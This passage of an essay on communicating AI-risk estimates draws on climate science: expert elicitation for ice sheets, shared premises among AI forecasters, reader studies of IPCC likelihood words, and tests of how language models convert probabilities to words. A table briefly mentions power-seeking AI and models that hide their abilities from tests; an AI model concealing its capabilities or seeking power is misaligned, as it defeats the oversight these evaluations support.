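A panel on AI should also be careful about excluding people because their estimates seem implausible. Scientists first became suspicious of the fast-warming models because of their projections, but they could check the models against measurements and ancient climates. A panel that excluded everyone above 50% or below 0.1% would have no comparable evidence, so it would be choosing its answer by choosing whom to exclude.

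### How climate sensitivity was narrowed

For decades, better models did little to narrow the range of estimates for climate sensitivity. Knutti and colleagues compared three generations of models, whose estimates had standard deviations of 0.78, 0.92 and 0.69°C. The improvement was small even though the computation required had risen at least a hundredfold.

Progress came from combining different kinds of evidence. In a 2020 review, Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined an understanding of physical processes, such as how clouds and water vapor amplify or weaken warming, with the temperature record since the 19th century and evidence from ancient climates. Those climates included the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago.

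| Assessment | Likely (at least 66%) | Very likely (at least 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | No range given |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–4.1°C | 2.2–4.9°C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |

Carbon Brief gives the 2020 ranges. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, and its likely range was half as wide as in 2013. The IPCC had high confidence in the 2°C lower limit but only medium confidence in the 5°C upper limit.

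Each kind of evidence has a different weakness. The historical record can't easily rule out a high sensitivity, because air pollution has hidden an uncertain amount of warming. Estimates of ice-age temperatures come from indirect traces such as chemicals in sediments. But a mistake about air pollution wouldn't affect the ice-age estimate, so it would be a coincidence if both were wrong in the same direction. Suppose each of the three kinds of evidence would be twice as probable at a true sensitivity of 3°C as at 5°C. If their errors are independent, together they favor 3°C by 8 to 1. Three studies that relied on the same estimate of air pollution might favor it by little more than 2 to 1.

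### Ice sheets, where experts replaced the models

The climate question that most resembles AI risk is how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will add to sea level. Because scientists distrusted their ice-sheet models, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked specialists for their judgments and published the results in 2013. The specialists' combined estimate of the contribution by 2100 had a median of 29 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm.

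Structured expert judgment is a form of expert elicitation that tests the experts as well as asking for their views. Each expert gives ranges for a set of quantities from the field whose true values the researchers can look up. Experts get more weight in the final result if their ranges contain the true values about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be useful. Many famous scientists do poorly on these tests and get little weight.

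In 2019, Bamber, Aspinall and three colleagues published a larger exercise with 22 experts. They asked about two levels of warming by 2100, relative to preindustrial temperatures:

| Warming | Median ice-sheet contribution by 2100 | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The experts had become less certain since the Fifth Assessment, despite several more years of research, mainly because they were unsure how ice flow would respond to warming. Growing uncertainty can be a sign of learning. Anthropic's higher risk rating in August 2026 may be another example.

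The researchers also asked how the ice sheets' behavior was connected, for instance whether rapid loss in West Antarctica would make rapid loss in Greenland more likely. Allowing for these connections raised the estimates by about 15%. AI surveys that ask about each risk separately leave out such connections.

The Sixth Assessment used the 2019 results but labeled the projections that relied on them "low confidence" and kept them separate from its main projections. An AI panel could likewise print elicited probabilities of catastrophe in a separate table marked "low confidence" and explain who answered and what they assumed. This would depart from the IPCC's usual rules for likelihoods, but it would give the minister a number without presenting it as an established finding.

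The test questions are harder to adapt to AI. Ice-sheet experts answer questions about ice, while AI experts would have to answer questions about benchmarks, incidents or investment. A good score would show that they know how uncertain they are about current AI, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can judge the risk of a catastrophe caused by systems that nobody has built.

### Mapping what AI forecasters share

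AI researchers can ask forecasters which premises their estimates depend on, although they can't trace the origins of an opinion the way climate scientists trace the origins of code. The table gives some likely examples of these premises.

| What people agree on | What they may share | More independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early dates for automated AI research | The trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete | Records of how much research companies actually hand over to AI |
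| A high risk of catastrophe | The premise that capable AI systems will seek power | Incidents in which AI systems had a real opportunity to gain power |
| A low risk of catastrophe | The premise that the world changes slowly | Records of how quickly businesses and armies have adopted AI |
| A low risk from one company's models | Tests that fail if a model can hide its abilities | Outside examination of how the model works internally |

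The timeline revisions of November 2026 show why it is worth checking what evidence each forecaster relied on. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on AI's effect on research at one company, and Dwarkesh Patel relied partly on AI's progress in mathematics, so their agreement is worth something. If the forecasters had all reacted to the same result, their agreement would have counted as roughly one piece of evidence. But both kinds of evidence measure what the latest AI models can do, and neither is independent evidence about whether progress will continue at the same rate.

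A premise that several arguments share also limits what they can show together. Suppose five arguments for an AI catastrophe all assume that capable systems will seek power, and a reader thinks that assumption is 30% likely to be true. The arguments can't justify a probability above 30% for a catastrophe caused by power-seeking systems, however good they are. A sixth argument with the same premise would add little. An argument that a small group of people could use AI to seize control could add more, because it doesn't need that premise.

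Shared premises do no harm if they are true. All climate models assume that energy is conserved, and this is no reason to distrust their agreement. Climate models can also be tested against past climates, such as the last ice age. AI forecasters have no shared principles that are as well tested, and no comparable past events to test their ideas against. When they agree, it is much harder to tell whether they have all understood something about AI or have all accepted the same plausible story.

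Until more AI forecasts resolve, any figure for the correlation between experts' errors will be a guess. Survey researchers could still calculate the effective number of experts for several plausible correlations and report the results beside the number who took part.

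## What readers understand from words, numbers and confidence levels

A careful estimate can still mislead a minister who reads it differently from how the panel meant it. Psychologists have tested this mostly with the IPCC's likelihood words, because the IPCC's official table of probability ranges lets them compare readers' interpretations with the intended ones. Readers' interpretations often fall far outside the official ranges, and printing the range in the sentence reduces these misreadings but doesn't eliminate them. None of the experiments below used statements about AI risk, so their results may not carry over exactly.

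### Readers pull words toward the middle

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words. A second could open the IPCC's table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to the word; one saw the official range and the other a narrower one.

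| Term | Official range | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numerical range, the typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, the same as "unlikely", although about half of these readers could have looked up the range. An error of this size can change a decision. The $1 trillion precaution breaks even at 20%, so a minister who read "very unlikely" as 33% would pay for it, and one who read it as 17% would not.

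Overall, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official ranges when the sentence had no numbers, compared with 41% when numbers were included. Half the readers who saw the numbers still put some of the terms in the wrong order.

The wording of the sentences probably caused some of the error. Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences to get enough examples of the negative terms, and three of the new versions were double negatives. One described heat waves as very unlikely not to become more frequent, which would slow most readers down.

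A much larger study found the same pattern, however. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes results from almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. They read eight IPCC sentences, either with the official table available or with the numerical range beside each word. In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of readers interpreted the words as the IPCC does, and only 40% did when they saw the numbers. Some of the others may have answered with their own view of the climate instead of the IPCC's.

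Budescu would print a numerical range beside every probability term and change the ranges to match ordinary usage. Ranges based on how American readers use the words matched about 40% of British and Australian interpretations, compared with 26% for the official IPCC ranges. Changing the ranges would help with everyday forecasts but could make estimates of AI catastrophe less clear, because ordinary readers use "very unlikely" more broadly than the IPCC does, and the IPCC's term already covers both 0.1% and 10%.

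Translation makes this harder for an international panel. *Lost in translation?* reports that Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' did, and also varied more from person to person. In the larger study, printing the numerical ranges made interpretations more alike across languages.

Readers may misunderstand the IPCC's wording without objecting to it, because people who misread a word usually don't know it. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries, saw no need for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote him as saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the wording and that none "raised any serious objection".

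### What "unlikely" suggests

A likelihood word can also direct a reader's attention toward or away from an outcome. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents read forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They gave the two phrases similar probabilities, averaging 24% and 19%. They also completed a sentence about a possible flood, and 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

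The participants also completed a forecast by choosing an amount of sea-level rise after looking at a graph of projections. When the forecast used "unlikely", 60% chose an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11% when it used "a small possibility". So a reader told that losing control of AI is "unlikely" may think of an extreme scenario and of reasons to dismiss it. Together with the Illinois results, this means that a negative term can raise the number a reader has in mind while still drawing attention away from the danger.

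"Unlikely" also made scientists seem divided. In another experiment, 802 people read one of four statements from the IPCC about global warming of 3°C and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree.

| Wording | Average estimate of scientists who agree | Readers who focused on the outcome happening |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| A small probability of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% |
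| A 10–33% probability of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| Likely not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

The numerical range had much the same effect as "a small probability", which is another reason to print numbers. But no group in this experiment saw the word and the range together, the format Budescu recommends, so "unlikely (10–33%)" might keep some of the word's dismissive effect.

Evidence is mixed on whether the wording changes how much people worry. Concern was about the same for all four statements in this experiment, but in a later one with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". The wording explained roughly 7% of the variation in concern about temperature and 5% for winter rainfall. Juanchich and colleagues also cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small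 probability".

The effect on apparent agreement varied even more. Psychologists often measure such effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In newspaper headlines, replacing "unlikely" with "a small possibility" raised the apparent agreement among scientists by 1.17 for a forecast of higher temperatures in Australia, but by only 0.21 for one of less rain in Africa. The effect was weaker when a forecast went beyond what readers expected. Some readers may have disagreed that the outcome was unlikely and assumed that scientists would too. If so, a person who already fears an AI catastrophe would be more inclined than a skeptic to assume that only a minority of experts consider it unlikely.

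Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases like "a small probability" for low-probability outcomes that the evidence supports. These phrases direct attention toward the outcome, so they aren't neutral either. If a company called a 5% chance "unlikely" and a campaign group called it "a small probability", both would be truthful, but they could leave readers with different impressions.

### Grave outcomes and failed reassurances

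People also take a probability word to mean a higher chance when the outcome is worse, according to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). In one study, they took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions in the study were equally common. One explanation is that people often soften bad news out of politeness, so listeners adjust for it.

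People read the same word as a lower probability when the event is rarer, and as a higher one when it is more severe. An AI catastrophe would be both extremely severe and unprecedented, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger. One reader could easily take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability because of the death toll, while another takes it to mean a lower one because nothing like it has happened. A number should leave less room for both adjustments.

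A panel also has to consider how its reputation will be affected if an event it called unlikely occurs. According to Ulmer and colleagues, confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while people who hedged keep more of their listeners' trust. Panels that publish many forecasts can hardly avoid this problem. If a panel gives a 10% chance to each of 20 unrelated AI incidents, there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen. Two incidents would match the forecasts, but the public may remember only the incidents. If the panel had printed "10%" each time instead of only "unlikely", it could show that it had expected about two.

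Ratings can also cause alarm when people mistake them for measures of risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gives the example of processed meat, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed in Group 1 of its list of carcinogens in 2015. The classification concerns whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. Many people were alarmed because the announcement hadn't made this clear. Android Central made the same kind of mistake when it described OpenAI's "Critical" rating as a threat level.

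### What specialists do with a confidence rating

The IPCC's paired scales rely on readers to keep likelihood and confidence apart. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* by surveying experts who were contributing to IPCC reports in 2018 and should find the distinction easy. Of these experts, 346 opened the survey, though many skipped questions. Respondents gave probability ranges for "likely" and "very unlikely", each with either high or medium confidence.

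A term's official range is the same at every confidence level. But the experts' ranges were about 3.4 percentage points wider at medium confidence than at high confidence, and both ends moved toward 50%. Half of the experts' ranges for "likely" fell within the official range at high confidence, but only 18% did at medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%.

So the experts were using the confidence rating to adjust the probability. This is reasonable when the evidence is weak, but it means that "very unlikely (medium confidence)" conveys a higher probability than "very unlikely (high confidence)", even if the authors don't intend it. Officials have less practice with the scales and would probably find it even harder to interpret probability and confidence separately.

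The result also suggests a problem for Helgeson and colleagues' proposal to publish several ranges that widen as confidence rises. Many readers would expect the widest range to go with the lowest confidence, so a panel that published such ranges would have to explain them carefully. The two patterns are compatible, since the proposal draws several ranges from one body of evidence and the experts were interpreting a single word.

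Kause and colleagues tested only "high" and "medium" confidence, so their results don't show what specialists infer from "low confidence" or from a missing rating. Only 12% of the specialists declined to rate a finding with limited evidence and low agreement, although the IPCC's guidance calls for no rating in that case. An AI panel that applied the no-rating rule to loss of control would need an editor to enforce it.

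Some experts disliked the system for other reasons. One reported evidence and agreement separately because they couldn't be "squashed into a single confidence statement". Another complained that people use uncertainty statements to dismiss the IPCC's findings.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The second complaint reflects a common fear, and experiments suggest that whether it is justified depends on how authors express the uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added that the number "could be somewhat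 higher or lower".

| What the text added | Effect on trust in the number (d) | Effect on trust in the source (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | 0.17 lower, not statistically significant | No real change |
| A statement that the number was uncertain | 0.75 lower | 0.28 lower |

A second experiment found the same pattern for trust in the number, but this time the verbal statement did not reduce trust in the source. The five experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website, had 5,780 participants in total. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, the best results came from calling a figure an estimate and giving its range.

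Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the source, while an unquantified warning could lower both. A second study, with 2,309 people, found that ranges also had little effect on trust in projections of future deaths, which are closer to AI forecasts than unemployment statistics are. However, Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists.

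These results are stronger evidence against vagueness than against using words. The verbal warnings didn't indicate how far off the number might be, but the range did. In earlier work, mild hedges such as "about" had no effect on trust. Anthropic's "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" and the IPCC's "limited evidence, low agreement" also don't indicate how large the uncertainty is, so they might lower trust in a similar way. Lower trust isn't always bad, because readers should trust a 25% estimate of AI catastrophe less than a hospital statistic, and making a weak number look more trustworthy doesn't help them.

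Readers also have trouble judging whether a range is wide. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, people perceived the number as about equally uncertain. In the Illinois experiment, by contrast, readers who saw narrower ranges in the text gave narrower ranges themselves. People can apparently notice how wide a range is without knowing whether that is wide for the subject. A panel that reports 0.1 to 25% should probably add that the highest estimate is 250 times the lowest.

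### When an AI system passes the message on

Many people now learn about a report from an AI summary, which may replace a number with a word or a word with a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher probabilities. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people.

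Petridis and colleagues then had each model turn a number into a word and, in a separate conversation, turn that word back into a number:

round-trip error = size of the difference between the original number and the recovered number

A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 6.6, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, did no better than that baseline, at 27. Stronger models released since then may do better. An error of 4.5 points matters little at 60%, but it would turn 0.1% into 4.6%. The test used whole numbers from 0 to 100, so it can't show whether any model would preserve the difference between 0.1% and 0.5%.

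The translation can also depend on whether the model treats the statement as true. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a word a higher probability when it describes a statement they treat as true, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. A model that treats AI catastrophe as far-fetched might therefore give a lower number for the panel's "unlikely" than one that treats it as plausible.

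Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the opposite task, choosing words for numbers. They gave nine models simulated predictions about subjects such as floods and cancer, and asked them to choose one of the IPCC's likelihood terms and one of seven terms for uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". A score of 1 meant a model used the full set of words in a consistent order. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. Its uncertainty score rose to 0.57 when uncertainty was measured another way, still far below its likelihood score. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", however uncertain the prediction was, and giving them the relevant statistics directly didn't help.

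The two studies point to errors in opposite directions. If models give "unlikely" a higher probability than people do, as Petridis and colleagues found, readers will tend to infer a lower risk from the word than the model's estimate. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models tended to use words that overstated the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so only very slightly. The studies used different tasks and models, so readers can't apply one simple correction to AI summaries.

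An AI summary seems more likely to keep a report's likelihood than its confidence rating. This is tentative, because copying a rating from a report is easier than choosing one from data, and none of the simulated predictions had a central probability below 5%. A panel could easily check this before publication by asking several widely used AI systems to summarize its draft. If they shortened "0.1 to 25%, with low confidence" to "unlikely", the panel could rewrite that sentence.
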